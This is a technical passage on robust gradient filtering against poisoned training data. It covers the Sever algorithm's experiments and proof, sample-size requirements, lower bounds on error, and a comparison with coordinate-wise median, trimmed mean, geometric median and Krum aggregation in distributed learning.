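For this reason, several small removals can work better than one large one. Removing the 2,000 highest scorers at once would catch all of group A but only about 30 gradients from group B, and the other 770 or so gradients removed would be honest. Removing 1,000, recomputing v and then removing another 1,000 would catch about 1,800 corrupted gradients.

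Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, note that an attacker can slow filtering by spreading corrupted points over d perpendicular directions, which can force the filter to run d times. Each run takes time roughly proportional to nd, so the total time is roughly proportional to nd².

Their remedy is to score points along many directions at once. If Σ is the covariance matrix, they form

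U = exp(αΣ)/tr exp(αΣ)

where exp is the matrix exponential and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score of gradient i is then (gᵢ − ḡ)ᵀU(gᵢ − ḡ). This is a weighted average of squared projections in which a direction's weight grows exponentially with its variance. At α = 0 all directions count equally and the score is the squared length of the centred gradient divided by d. As α grows without limit, it becomes Sever's score. Dong and colleagues found that values in between did better than either extreme, both in their proofs and in their experiments on outlier detection. A filter based on these scores runs in time proportional to nd, apart from logarithmic factors.

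Another reason to recompute the scores after each removal in Sever is that deleting examples changes the fitted parameters, which changes the gradient of every remaining example. The old scores were computed from gradients at the previous parameters, so they don't apply to the refitted model.

### Poisoned emails with no gradient

Diakonikolas and colleagues saw the effect of refitting most clearly in experiments with support vector machines. They first used synthetic data with 500 Gaussian features and tried 56 attacks at each level of corruption from 0.5% to 3%. The attack that most damaged the loss-based filter pushed that filter's test error above 30% at 1.5% corruption, while Sever stayed close to the 5.8% error of a model trained on clean data. Sever's error was at most 9.05% under the attack that damaged it most.

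They then trained a spam classifier on 4,137 Enron emails and tested it on another 1,035. With 5,116 features, the model had more parameters than training examples. They generated the poisoned data with an algorithm by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, whose attacks had already evaded several common outlier detectors. Every outlier filter ran for two rounds.

With 1% corruption, or about 41 poisoned emails, Sever's error under the worst attack was 7.34%, or 76 of the test emails. The baselines' errors ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%, or 139 to 212 emails. Sever's advantage was much clearer here than on the drug data, although its error was still more than double the 3% of a model trained on clean data. At least one baseline did well against each attack, but only Sever was consistently accurate.

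With 3% corruption, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%, still better than the baselines but no longer good. The error exceeded 7% in only six of the 48 attacks examined.

The support vector machine's hinge loss gives a zero gradient to any poisoned email that the current model classifies correctly and outside the margin. Such an email doesn't affect the current fit, but it also has almost no chance of a high score, however strange its features are.

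Histograms of the scores over three rounds show that some poisoned emails had enormous scores in the first round, while others were hidden among emails with scores near zero. After Sever removed the high scorers and retrained, the boundary between spam and legitimate mail moved, leaving some of the hidden emails on the wrong side. These emails now had large gradients, which damaged the new fit but also gave them large scores. After another removal, almost all the remaining poison had high scores, but the experiment allowed only two rounds of removal.

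When the researchers reran the six attacks with three rounds, the error never exceeded 7.4%. They reduced p so that three rounds removed about as many emails as two had. The improvement therefore came from the extra refit, not from removing more emails.

This is good evidence for refitting, but weaker evidence that three rounds are enough. The researchers added the third round after seeing which attacks had succeeded, and they report its effect only on those six attacks. Nothing obvious stops an attacker from planting another layer of poison that stays hidden until the third round. A stopping threshold removes the need to fix the number of rounds in advance, but it requires a good estimate of the variance of the honest gradients.

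### How much to remove

The total share removed is roughly p times r. If this is less than ε, some poison stays in even if the scores are perfect. If it is much more than ε, the filter discards honest data, which can itself introduce a bias. Deleting a fraction α of the honest gradients can move their mean by at most

σ√(α/(1 − α))

This limit is a third of σ if α is 10% and half of σ if α is 20%. The mean can move that far only if all the deleted gradients lie on the same side. The score ignores sign, so if the honest gradients are spread evenly about the centre, the filter removes gradients from both ends and the mean moves much less.

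Classification needs a larger allowance, because an attacker can put all the poison in one class. With n₊ and n₋ training examples in the two classes, Diakonikolas and colleagues removed this fraction of each class per round:

p = (n₊ + n₋)/min(n₊, n₋) · ε/r

For equal classes the total removed is 2ε, the same as in the regression tests. For unequal classes it can be much larger. Suppose 3,000 emails are legitimate, 1,000 are spam and ε is 3%. The attacker's 120 emails could all carry the spam label, and 120 is 12% of that class. The formula therefore removes 12% from each class, in two rounds of 6% or three of 4%. In the larger class, that means removing about 360 legitimate emails, even though there may be no poison there. The Enron data were extremely unbalanced, so the experiments also discarded clean emails in this way.

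For a given total, smaller removals and more rounds give hidden poison more chances to appear, but each round costs another training run.

All these choices depend on ε, which a defender rarely knows. The usual way to choose a setting is to try several and keep the one with the lowest average loss on held-out data. Prasad and colleagues point out that this fails when the held-out data also contain outliers, and that replacing the average with a robust one doesn't solve the problem because it also requires a value of ε.

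Prasad and colleagues instead propose choosing ε by a tournament. They train one model for each candidate ε and compare the models in pairs. For each pair, they find the region where the first model assigns the data a higher probability density than the second, and calculate how often each model predicts data should fall there. The model whose prediction is closer to the observed frequency wins, and they select the model with the fewest losses overall. In a linear regression test, this did about as well as using the true ε. The method works only for models that assign probabilities to data, and they present it as a heuristic.

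### Filtering at convergence or at every step

Sever filters gradients after training converges. In an appendix, Diakonikolas and colleagues describe an alternative that filters them at every step of gradient descent, starting each step from the full dataset. The two methods have similar running times in theory, but the researchers prefer Sever in practice because it usually needs only a few training runs.

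Sever takes much less computation than filtering the full dataset at every training step. In the example of 40,000 gradients in 400 dimensions, if the model is linear, computing all the gradients and finding v takes roughly 670 million multiplications, while an ordinary training step on a batch of 100 examples takes about 80,000. Filtering at each of 1,000 steps would therefore take about 670 billion multiplications. Four rounds of Sever, each with 1,000 ordinary steps and one filtering, would take about 3 billion.

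Filtering at convergence also works with any training program, including fast specialised solvers, because it uses only the finished model. But the program has to converge on the corrupted data, and an example with extreme features can make gradient descent very slow, even if it would run at a normal speed on the clean data alone. Least-squares regression avoids this problem because a formula gives its solution directly.

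Filtering at every step takes more computation but relies on a weaker assumption. Sever's guarantee requires one fixed set of good examples, making up at least 1 − ε of the data, whose gradients have bounded variance at every permitted parameter setting. Step-by-step filtering also needs a good set at each setting, but the set can change from one setting to another, so an example that is extreme at only a few settings is less of a problem.

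The method of Prasad and colleagues also makes a robust estimate at every step, but it does not score and remove gradients as Sever does. After discarding gross outliers, it splits the directions into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. It takes an ordinary average in the low-variance half and repeats the procedure in the high-variance half until one dimension is left. With 400 dimensions, this takes about nine rounds.

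The proof by Prasad and colleagues assumes a strongly convex loss and a fresh batch of data for each step. If 40,000 examples are split across 100 steps, each step gets only 400. The batches must be fresh because, after the first step, the parameters depend on the data already used, so that data's gradients at the new parameters are no longer independent samples. Prasad and colleagues regard the splitting as a convenience for the proof and think a more complex argument could probably remove it.

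Su and Xu give such an argument for distributed training in which each participant reuses a small, fixed dataset in every round. They prove that the filtered average is accurate at all parameter settings at once, so it does not matter which setting training reaches. Their theorem allows up to a quarter of the participants to be corrupted, and the attacker can take over different ones in each round, so permanently excluding participants would be of little use. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex expected loss and requires the total number of examples to grow at least as fast as d². For 400 parameters, d² is 160,000, before constants and logarithmic factors.

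Filtering every update takes less computation if participants send updates less often. In *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, Data and Diggavi (2020) let each participant take H training steps on its own data before sending the combined change to the server, which filters and averages these changes. Their guarantee covers non-convex losses and tolerates corruption of just under a quarter of the participants contacted in a round. It assumes a limit on the noise in each participant's gradients and a limit, κ, on how far any honest participant's average gradient can be from the overall average.

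Taking more local steps saves communication but allows more error. The error bound includes a term proportional to Hκ², where H is the number of local steps. This term remains even without corruption, and it is ten times as large with ten local steps as with one.

The guarantee also depends on the number of participants. If 10% of those contacted are corrupted, then in the most favourable setting the theorem permits, the bound on the chance of failure with 5,000 participants per round is about 0.2% in each round. Over 1,000 rounds this adds up to more than 100%, which guarantees nothing. With 10,000 participants per round, the total over 1,000 rounds is about 0.3%. Data and Diggavi also prove a version of the guarantee with no chance of failure, for participants who compute gradients on all their data instead of random batches.

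## What the filter guarantees, and the proof

The random cut-off allows Diakonikolas and colleagues to prove that Sever stops near a point where training on clean data could also have stopped. Their theorem assumes that a set of good examples makes up at least a fraction 1 − ε of the data and meets two conditions at every permitted parameter setting w:

- The variance condition: the gradients of the good examples have variance at most σ² in every direction.
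- The mean condition: the average gradient of the good examples is within σ√ε of the true gradient, meaning the gradient of the expected loss.

The theorem also assumes a training program that always returns a γ-approximate critical point of the average loss on the examples it receives. At such a point, no small permitted move lowers that loss faster than γ per unit of distance. If the parameters can move in any direction, this means the gradient has length at most γ.

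Under these assumptions, Sever returns a (γ + O(σ√ε))-approximate critical point of the expected loss with probability at least 9/10. Here O(σ√ε) means at most a fixed multiple of σ√ε, with the same multiple for every model and dataset. Quadrupling the corruption therefore doubles this term. The loss functions need not be convex. The probability comes only from the filter's random cut-offs, and the corrupted examples can be anything.

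### Where the dimension comes in

The error bound does not depend on d, the number of parameters. The bias is a single vector, so the proof compares it only with the variance along that vector's direction, which is at most σ² for good gradients. A rule based on a gradient's length has to allow for the total variance across all d directions, which can be as much as dσ².

But the number of examples needed to meet the conditions does grow with d. Even without corruption, the average of n gradients typically differs from the true mean by up to about σ√(d/n), because the errors in d coordinates add up. The mean condition allows only σ√ε, so n has to be at least about d/ε. With 1% corruption, this means 40,000 examples for 400 parameters and 100 million for a million parameters.

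The conditions also have to hold at every w at once, because training chooses w after seeing the data and the attacker influences the choice. To prove that they do, Diakonikolas and colleagues cover the parameter region and the set of directions with finite grids, so fine that neighbouring points behave almost alike. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, but the chance of a violation at any one of them shrinks exponentially with n. It is therefore enough for n to grow in proportion to d. Apart from a logarithmic factor, they require

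n ≥ constant · dL²/(σ²ε)

where L is the greatest distance of any clean gradient from the mean. This L can hide a further dependence on d. If the variance is σ² in every direction, L² is at least dσ², and the requirement becomes d²/ε, or 16 million examples in the case above. Su and Xu object that L may grow with both the dimension and the amount of data. In linear regression with Gaussian features, L is infinite. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a separate result for linear regression, which needs on the order of d⁵/ε² examples.

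For classifiers with a logistic or hinge loss, about d/ε examples are enough. The gradient in these models is the feature vector times a number between −1 and 1, so its squared projection on any direction is never larger than the feature vector's. A single bound on the features therefore bounds the gradients at every w.

*Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Gao, Lowy and colleagues, 2024) disputes Sever's general count and adds a term, dL⁴/σ⁴. This correction relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of a random quantity. Sever's proof cites a Chernoff bound, whose multiplicative form also uses the quantity's small average. With that form, the original count appears to be correct.

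Gao and colleagues also show how to lower the requirement to about d/ε for convex problems. Their method filters at every step of gradient descent, but first rounds w to the nearest point of a fixed grid and estimates the gradient there. The conditions then have to hold only at the grid points, and each grid point can have its own good set. If the expected loss is smooth and the grid is fine enough, rounding changes the true gradient by at most σ√ε. The grid is too large to store, but the program doesn't need to store it because it can find the nearest point by rounding each coordinate.

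### Corrupted gradients hold at least half of the total score

The proof of Sever's theorem starts with a single round in which the filter removes something, so the average score is above the stopping threshold of 12σ². We assume for now that at least two thirds of the original n examples remain in the set.

Let a be the distance along v between the average of the remaining good gradients and the average of all remaining gradients. The average score of the remaining good gradients is their variance along v plus a². This variance was at most σ² before any removals, and removals can at most double it while at least half of the good gradients remain. The average good score is therefore at most 2σ² + a².

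Suppose first that a is at most 2σ. The average good score is then at most 6σ², which is less than half of the overall average. The good gradients therefore account for less than half of the total score, however many of them there are.

If a is larger than 2σ, then 2σ² is less than a²/2, and the average good score is below 1.5a². Suppose there are q good gradients for every corrupted one. The corrupted gradients must balance the good ones about the overall average, so they lie on average qa away on the other side, and their average score is at least q²a². For each corrupted gradient, the q good ones have a total score below 1.5qa². The corrupted gradients therefore account for more than half of the total score whenever q is at least 1.5, which means they make up at most 40% of the set.

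### The filter removes at most 11εn examples

With a random cut-off, the expected number of examples removed from a group is proportional to the group's total score. Each round therefore removes, on average, at least as many corrupted examples as good ones. An unlucky series of cut-offs could still remove many good examples, and the next step of the proof bounds the probability of this.

Let M be the number of corrupted examples still in the set plus the number of good examples removed so far. M starts at no more than εn, rises by one with each good removal and falls by one with each corrupted removal. Whatever happened in earlier rounds, each round removes on average at least as many corrupted examples as good ones, so M's expected change is zero or negative. This makes M a supermartingale. M also can't fall below zero, and by a standard inequality, a non-negative supermartingale has at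 most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value. If the chance were higher, stopping when M first reached that level would give M an expected value above its starting value, which is impossible for a supermartingale.

With probability at least 9/10, the filter removes at most 10εn good examples. It can't remove more than εn corrupted ones, so it removes at most 11εn in total. For 40,000 examples and 1% corruption, the limit is 4,400 removals, of which up to 4,000 could be good examples.

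This argument also shows why Sever needs one good set for all parameter settings. Each refit changes the gradients, but M still counts the same examples. If an example could be good at one setting and bad at another, M could jump between rounds even if the filter removed nothing.

### From small variance to small bias

The loop ends when the average score is at most 12σ². Because v is the direction of largest variance, the remaining gradients then have variance at most 12σ² in every direction.

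The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a limit on the bias. Under the inequality, m numbers add up to at most √m times the square root of the sum of their squares. If a set has variance s² in some direction, a fraction α of its members can therefore contribute at most s√α to the set's average in that direction, measured from its mean. The earlier limit on the effect of deletions, s√(α/(1 − α)), comes from this and is close to s√α when α is small.

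The proof applies this limit twice and then uses the mean condition:

1. Deleting the remaining corrupted gradients, at most εn of them, moves the average of the survivors by at most about √12 · σ√ε, or 3.5σ√ε.
2. Restoring the good gradients that the filter removed, at most 10εn of them, moves the average by at most about √10 · σ√ε, or 3.2σ√ε.
3. The average of the full good set is within σ√ε of the true gradient.

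The total is about 7.6σ√ε when ε is very small. With the exact fractions, it is 0.80σ for 1% corruption and 1.6σ for 3%. Diakonikolas and colleagues state only the order of the error. Their printed proof has some slips in constants and powers, but these do not affect the result.

The last step uses the fact that the training program returns a w at which no permitted move lowers the average loss on the surviving examples faster than γ. The true gradient differs from the average gradient of those examples by at most the bias just calculated. So no permitted move can lower the expected loss faster than γ plus that bias, as the theorem states.

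According to the 2025 University of Washington lecture, some preprocessing reduces the maximum number of rounds from n to a multiple of d, but it is still unknown whether any such method can guarantee success with a number of training runs that grows only as a power of log d.

### Stability, the condition behind the proof

The proof relies on the property that deleting a few honest gradients cannot move their average far. This is more general than assuming that the gradients are Gaussian. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) defined the property formally in *Resilience*. A set of points is (s, ε)-resilient around a centre μ if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points has its average within s of μ. A set with variance at most σ² in every direction is resilient with s proportional to σ√ε.

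Resilience alone is enough to estimate a mean. Steinhardt and colleagues search the corrupted data for any resilient subset of (1 − ε)n points and output its average. This subset and the true good set share at least (1 − 2ε)n points. Each set's average is close to the average of the shared points, so the two averages are close to each other. However, the search takes exponential time.

Stability adds a condition on the variance, which makes fast algorithms possible. Diakonikolas and Kane define it for distributions with variance 1 in every direction. A set is (ε, δ)-stable if every subset with at least a fraction 1 − ε of its points satisfies two requirements in every direction:

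- its average is within δ of the true mean;
- its variance, measured about the true mean, is within δ²/ε of 1.

They then prove that if the good points are stable and the corrupted set has variance at most 1 + λ in every direction, its average is within O(δ + √(ελ)) of the true mean. They report that every known robust mean estimator uses stability or a variant of it.

Uncorrupted data can include a few extreme points that break the condition, but the analysis can count these as corrupted. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) proves that a sample from any distribution with finite covariance contains a large stable subset, except with exponentially small probability. Sever's theorem for linear regression similarly excludes examples with very long feature vectors from the good set.

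### Convex and strongly convex losses

If the loss is convex, an approximate critical point also has close to the minimum loss. Let g = γ + O(σ√ε) be the error in Sever's theorem, and consider the straight path from the returned parameters to the best ones. The loss initially falls at a rate of at most g, and convexity means that this rate can't increase along the path. The total drop is therefore at most g times the path's length. If the permitted region has radius R, the path is at most 2R long, so the excess loss is at most 2gR.

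No algorithm can do better than this in general. Gao and colleagues construct convex problems on a region of diameter D for which every method has an excess loss of at least a constant times

Dσ√ε + Dσ√(d/n)

with probability at least one half. The first term is the cost of corruption and the second is the cost of having only n examples. Their own algorithm matches both terms, up to logarithmic factors in the second.

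If the loss is strongly convex, so that the slope along the path rises at a rate of at least m, the slope reaches zero within a distance g/m and the excess loss is at most g²/(2m). With an accurate training program, this limit is proportional to σ²ε/m. Halving the corruption therefore lowers the limit by half, compared with about 29% for a loss that is only convex.

When σ grows with distance from the best parameters, the repeated runs described earlier keep narrowing the region only if m is large enough compared with √ε times the rate at which σ grows. For linear regression with noise of variance 1, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, if the other conditions hold, the final parameters are within O(√ε) of the true ones.

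The corresponding result for support vector machines is much weaker. The proof restricts the parameters to a ball of radius ε^(−1/4) to keep R finite, and the excess loss is then of order ε^(1/4). For 1% corruption that is about 0.32 before constants, which is large given that a classifier whose parameters are all zero has a hinge loss of only 1.

In federated learning, each participant can average the gradients of its k local examples, which reduces the variance of an honest update to σ²/k. With N examples in total and q corrupted participants, Su and Xu obtain a parameter error of order √(q/N) + √(d/N) for a strongly convex expected loss. Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants are corrupted, each participant holds 400 examples, and the model has 400 parameters. Ignoring constants, the corruption term is about 0.016 and the ordinary sampling term is about 0.032. Corruption therefore need not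 be the main source of error, even when a tenth of the participants are corrupted.

### What a critical point is worth in a neural network

For a non-convex loss, the gradient can be small at a poor model. For instance, the loss x² − y² has zero gradient at the origin but falls in both directions along the y axis. The origin is a saddle point, and Sever's theorem does not exclude such points.

*Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger guarantee. Its method finds points where the gradient is small and the loss does not curve downwards much in any direction, which excludes saddles like this one. The method needs about d²/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, and its error does not depend on d. The paper applies it to recovering a low-rank matrix from corrupted measurements.

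Another approach is to start training close to a good solution. Guarantees for robust descent usually rely on strong convexity and smoothness, which hold only locally in non-convex problems. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) studies one such problem, recovering a signal from measurements that have lost their signs, and uses a robust spectral calculation to find the starting point. The paper describes this first step as the poorly understood part of robust non-convex methods.

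Ordinary neural network training doesn't guarantee a global minimum either, so a critical point is a reasonable target. But a network's loss has many critical points, and the theorem does not determine which one Sever reaches, so an attacker might steer training from one to another. A model can also have a tiny gradient on the clean data and still misclassify a few inputs the attacker has chosen, because rare inputs barely affect the expected loss.

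### Why bounded variance cannot give less than σ√ε

Two simple distributions show that the √ε is unavoidable when only the variance bound is known. Suppose honest gradients along some direction are always zero under distribution A, while under distribution B they are σ/√ε with probability ε and zero otherwise. Both distributions have variance at most σ², but A has mean 0 and B has mean σ√ε.

If B is the true distribution, an attacker who can replace a fraction ε of the data can set every nonzero gradient to zero, so the data look exactly as they would under A. Any algorithm must give the same answer in both cases, so its error is at least σ√ε/2 in one of them. With 1% corruption, the rare gradients are 10σ from zero, and the two means differ by 0.1σ. Diakonikolas and Kane give the general form of this argument.

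An attacker can reach the same order of error against a spectral filter with a single tight cluster. Suppose the honest gradients have variance σ² along some direction, and the corrupted ones all sit at distance e from the honest mean in that direction. The total variance along it is (1 − ε)σ² + ε(1 − ε)e². If the filter tolerates a variance of kσ², the attacker can choose e to make the total exactly that. The average then moves by

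εe = σ√(ε(k − 1 + ε)/(1 − ε))

For ε = 10% and k = 9, the cluster lies about 9.5σ out and moves the average by about 0.95σ. The filter removes nothing, because the variance does not exceed the threshold. A threshold of k = 9 is realistic, since Lee and colleagues report thresholds of about 4.5 to 9 times the estimated honest variance for the original filter. With Sever's k = 12 and 1% corruption, the cluster moves the average by 0.33σ, which is below the limit of 0.80σ derived above.

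Lowering the threshold has limited benefit. With k = 1, the formula gives a shift of just 0.11σ for 10% corruption. But a variance bound allows honest gradients to vary much less than σ² in some directions. If they do not vary at all along the attacker's direction, the attacker's cluster can account for all the variance the threshold permits and move the average by σ√(kε/(1 − ε)), which is a third of σ for k = 1 and ε = 10%. Attackers can exploit the variance limit further when a defence filters a network's parameters in separate chunks, which a later section covers.

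### Assumptions that allow a smaller error

Reducing the error below σ√ε requires more information about the honest gradients. Lighter tails limit rare, distant gradients like those of distribution B, and a known covariance allows a threshold just above the honest variance. The table shows the best order of error under different assumptions, omitting constants.

| What is known about the honest gradients | Order of the error | ε = 1% | ε = 5% |
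|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most σ² | σ√ε | 0.10σ | 0.22σ |
| Variance exactly σ² in every direction, bounded fourth moments | σε^(3/4) | 0.03σ | 0.11σ |
| Variance exactly σ² in every direction, tails no heavier than Gaussian | σε√log(1/ε) | 0.02σ | 0.09σ |
| Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction | σε | 0.01σ | 0.05σ |

Diakonikolas and Kane give polynomial-time algorithms for the first three rows. An efficient algorithm can reach the Gaussian row's error if the attacker can only add points. Against the strong attacker, a broad class of algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages, needs more than polynomial time to get below the third row's error. Smaller errors also require more samples, about d/ε² for the third row compared with d/ε for the first. With 400 dimensions and 1% corruption, that means 4 million samples instead of 40,000.

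Knowing the covariance is often the harder requirement to meet. Steinhardt and colleagues achieve an error of order σε^(3/4) assuming only bounded fourth moments, but their result relies on a slow search for a resilient subset. *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (2026) adapts a filter to the gradients of many related learning tasks and calls the need for the true covariance impractical in most cases. It uses an estimate instead, so its guarantee includes the estimate's error.

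Gradients rarely meet the stronger assumptions. Their covariance changes as the parameters change, and Su and Xu point out that gradients have heavier tails than Gaussian data even in the simplest linear regression. Diakonikolas and colleagues wanted an error close to linear in ε for Sever, but noted in 2019 that every known method with an error below √ε needed either strong assumptions, such as Gaussian data, or a very large amount of computation.

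### How far the theorem covers the experiments

The first step of the proof assumed that at least two thirds of the examples remain. The filter may remove up to 11εn examples, so 11ε can be at most one third, which limits ε to 1/33, or about 3%. The printed theorem doesn't include this limit, although its corollaries require ε to be below an unspecified constant. The proof therefore doesn't cover the 400-dimensional example, which has 5% corruption. Sever's tests on support vector machines use at most 3% corruption, but its regression tests use up to 10%.

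The 3% limit on ε comes from the proof and is not the point at which spectral filters fail. Diakonikolas and Kane accept a success probability of 2/3 in their version of the argument. Doing the same here lowers the cap on removals from 11εn to 4εn and raises the limit on ε to 1/12 (about 8%). Su and Xu's gradual weighting allows ε up to 1/4.

The experiments also use far less data than the theorems assume. For the synthetic regression data, with 500 features and 10% corruption, d⁵/ε² is about 3 × 10¹⁵, but the training set had 5,000 examples. For the spam data with 1% corruption, d/ε is about 510,000, more than 120 times the number of training emails. The proof is conservative and shows only that these sample sizes are sufficient, so Sever can work with much less data, but the theorems do not explain why it did.

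A guarantee that does not depend on d can still be too loose to be useful. Lee and colleagues prove that the expected bias of their faster filter, RandEigen, is at most √20 · (2/ε + 2) times σ, for ε up to 1/12. This factor is about 116 when ε is 1/12 and about 900 when ε is 1%, so the guarantee weakens as the corruption shrinks. Their tests, which go up to 20% corruption, are much better evidence for the method than this bound.

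Sever's proof also does not apply to the fixed-share rule used in its experiments, because removing gradients by rank does not balance the expected numbers of good and corrupted gradients removed.

Checking the variance at the end recovers part of the guarantee. The limit on the bias depends only on how many examples the filter removed and how much the remaining gradients vary, so it applies to any removal rule. In the regression tests, the filter removed about 2εn examples in total. If ε is 10%, the two conditions hold at the final parameters and the largest remaining variance is 2σ², the same calculation limits the bias to about 1.4σ. For a remaining variance of 12σ², the limit is about 2.2σ. The check requires computing the top singular direction once more, and it still needs a reliable value for σ.

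## Comparison with the median and the trimmed mean

A spectral filter needs a value for σ², a top singular direction and enough gradients to find that direction. Two older rules need none of these. The coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean split the n gradients into d separate lists, one for each coordinate, and summarise each list on its own. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define them as follows:

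- Entry j of the coordinate-wise median is the ordinary median of the n gradients' entries in position j.
- Entry j of the trimmed mean is the average of the entries in position j after discarding the largest βn and the smallest βn of them. The trimming fraction β lies between 0 and ½, and (1 − 2β)n entries remain.

Two other common rules, the geometric median and Krum, work with whole vectors. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the gradients. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, is designed for cases where at most q of the n gradients are corrupted. It returns the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − q − 2 nearest neighbours.

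### The rules on seven gradients

The table below lists six honest gradients, which average zero, and one corrupted gradient.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Second coordinate | 2 | −2 | 1 | −3 | 3 | −1 | 10 |

The rules give these results:

| Rule | Output | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (1.43, 1.43) | 2.02 |
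| Coordinate-wise median | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 1/7 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.85 |
| Geometric median | (0.08, 0.60) | 0.61 |
| Krum, q = 1 | (−1, 1) | 1.41 |
| Average after removing the top scorer along v | (0, 0) | 0 |

Without the corrupted gradient, the median of each coordinate would be 0, halfway between −1 and 1. The corrupted gradient adds one high value, which raises the median to 1. The trimmed mean discards both the 10 and the −3, and the remaining honest values have a mean of 0.6. Krum picks gradient C, which is closer overall to its four nearest neighbours than any other gradient is to its own.

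The top singular direction is the diagonal, along which the corrupted gradient has a score of 147 and no honest gradient has a score above 24. Removing the gradient with the highest score therefore removes the corrupted one and keeps all the honest ones. But the variance along the diagonal is only 5.4 times the largest honest variance, so a filter with the threshold from Sever's proof, 12σ², would remove nothing and return the plain average.

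If the attacker moves the corrupted gradient to (1000, 1000), the average becomes (143, 143). The median, the trimmed mean and Krum give the same results as before, and the geometric median barely changes.

### Why small errors add up

Suppose the honest values in one coordinate are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the attacker places a fraction ε of all the values above them. Half of all values lie below the median t, and these are all honest, so

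(1 − ε)Φ(t) = ½

where Φ(t) is the share of honest values below t. With 5% corruption, t is 0.066. This is a tiny error for one coordinate, but the same corrupted gradients can be high in every coordinate at once. The bias is then 0.066√d, which is 1.3 in 400 dimensions and 66 in a million.

The corrupted values needn't be extreme to move the median, because any value above it moves it equally far. In the running example of 40,000 gradients in 400 dimensions, the attacker could set every coordinate of the 2,000 corrupted gradients to 1, giving each a length of 20, the same as a typical honest gradient. The median would still move by 1.3 and a trimmed mean with β = 5% by 1.1, so both would do worse than the plain average, which has no defence and would move by 1.0.

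The filter removes all the corrupted gradients in the same attack in one round. They all lie 20 units out along the diagonal on which every coordinate is equal, so the variance along that diagonal is about 20, compared with about 1 in other directions. Each corrupted gradient scores 361, while honest ones score 2 on average. Because the corrupted gradients share the highest score, any random cut-off removes all of them, along with about 210 honest gradients on average.

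The median and the trimmed mean treat each coordinate separately, while the filter also checks diagonal directions. If corrupted gradients are shifted slightly in each of 400 coordinates, those shifts combine into a large one along a diagonal, where honest gradients vary no more than along any axis. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, use this difference to divide defences into "weak" ones, whose worst-case bias grows with √d, and "strong" ones, for which it does not.

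The geometric median is also weak, even though it doesn't treat coordinates separately. At the geometric median, the unit vectors pointing towards the gradients add up to zero. A corrupted gradient far out in one direction contributes a full unit in that direction. An uncorrupted gradient is about √d away, mostly in unrelated directions, so once the geometric median moves a distance s in the corrupted direction, each uncorrupted gradient pulls it back by only about s/√d. The total pulls from the two groups balance when s is about √d · ε/(1 − ε).

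The next table compares the rules when 5% of the gradients are corrupted and the honest gradients have variance 1 in every direction. It leaves out ordinary sampling error for every rule except Krum.

| Rule | Bias, d = 400 | Bias, d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.3 | 66 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 5% | 2.3 | 113 |
| Geometric median | 1.05 | 53 |
| Krum | about 17 | nearly 1,000 |
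| Spectral filter, threshold 12σ² | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The first three rows assume that the corrupted values lie far from the honest ones. Krum has its error even without an attack, because it returns a single gradient without averaging, and an honest gradient lies about √d from the mean. The filter's figure is the largest bias it could miss, as calculated earlier.

Below about 130 dimensions, the median does better than the filter, because its bias of 0.066√d is smaller than the filter's 0.76. A filter with a lower threshold would start to beat the median at a lower dimension, but setting that threshold would require more accurate knowledge of the honest gradients' variance.

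### Gaussian coordinates and the worst case

For Gaussian coordinates, the median's bias is of order ε√d, and the trimmed mean's is larger by a factor of about √log(1/ε). If only the variance is known, the bias can be of order √(εd), which is much larger when ε is small.

For example, suppose each coordinate of an honest gradient independently follows distribution B from the previous section. It equals σ/√ε with probability ε and zero otherwise, so its mean is σ√ε. The median of each coordinate is zero, and a trimmed mean with β = ε removes nearly all the rare large values, so both rules miss the mean by about σ√ε in every coordinate. The total bias in d dimensions is about σ√(εd). With ε = 5%, that is 4.5σ in 400 dimensions and 224σ in a million, compared with σ√ε, or 0.22σ, for the best possible rule.

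Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* that the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all have a worst-case error of at least this order under bounded variance. They and Choudhary and colleagues also list √(εd) as an upper bound on the median's error, but that bound holds only if the skew of the honest values is limited. For example, a coordinate that is 0 with probability 51% and 1 with probability 49% has a mean of 0.49, a median of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If every coordinate has this distribution, the median is off by almost one standard deviation in each, even without corruption.

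### Rates for distributed training

In distributed training, each participant averages the gradients of its own k examples, which makes honest updates both less variable and less skewed. Yin and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent with the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean can exploit this. For a strongly convex expected loss and a fixed number of parameters, the final error with n participants is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

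ε/√k + 1/√(nk)

for the trimmed mean. The median has an extra term of 1/k, which comes from the remaining skew. The factor 1/√k is the typical sampling error of one participant's gradient, and 1/√(nk) is the usual sampling error with nk examples in all. No method can improve on the trimmed mean's rate when the data are Gaussian.

These guarantees require different assumptions. The median's requires gradients with bounded total variance and bounded skewness. The trimmed mean's requires gradients whose tails shrink at least exponentially, and a trimming fraction β no smaller than the true ε, whereas the median can be computed without knowing ε. The median's extra error is negligible when each participant has at least as many examples as there are participants, while the trimmed mean's rate remains useful even if each participant has only a few examples.

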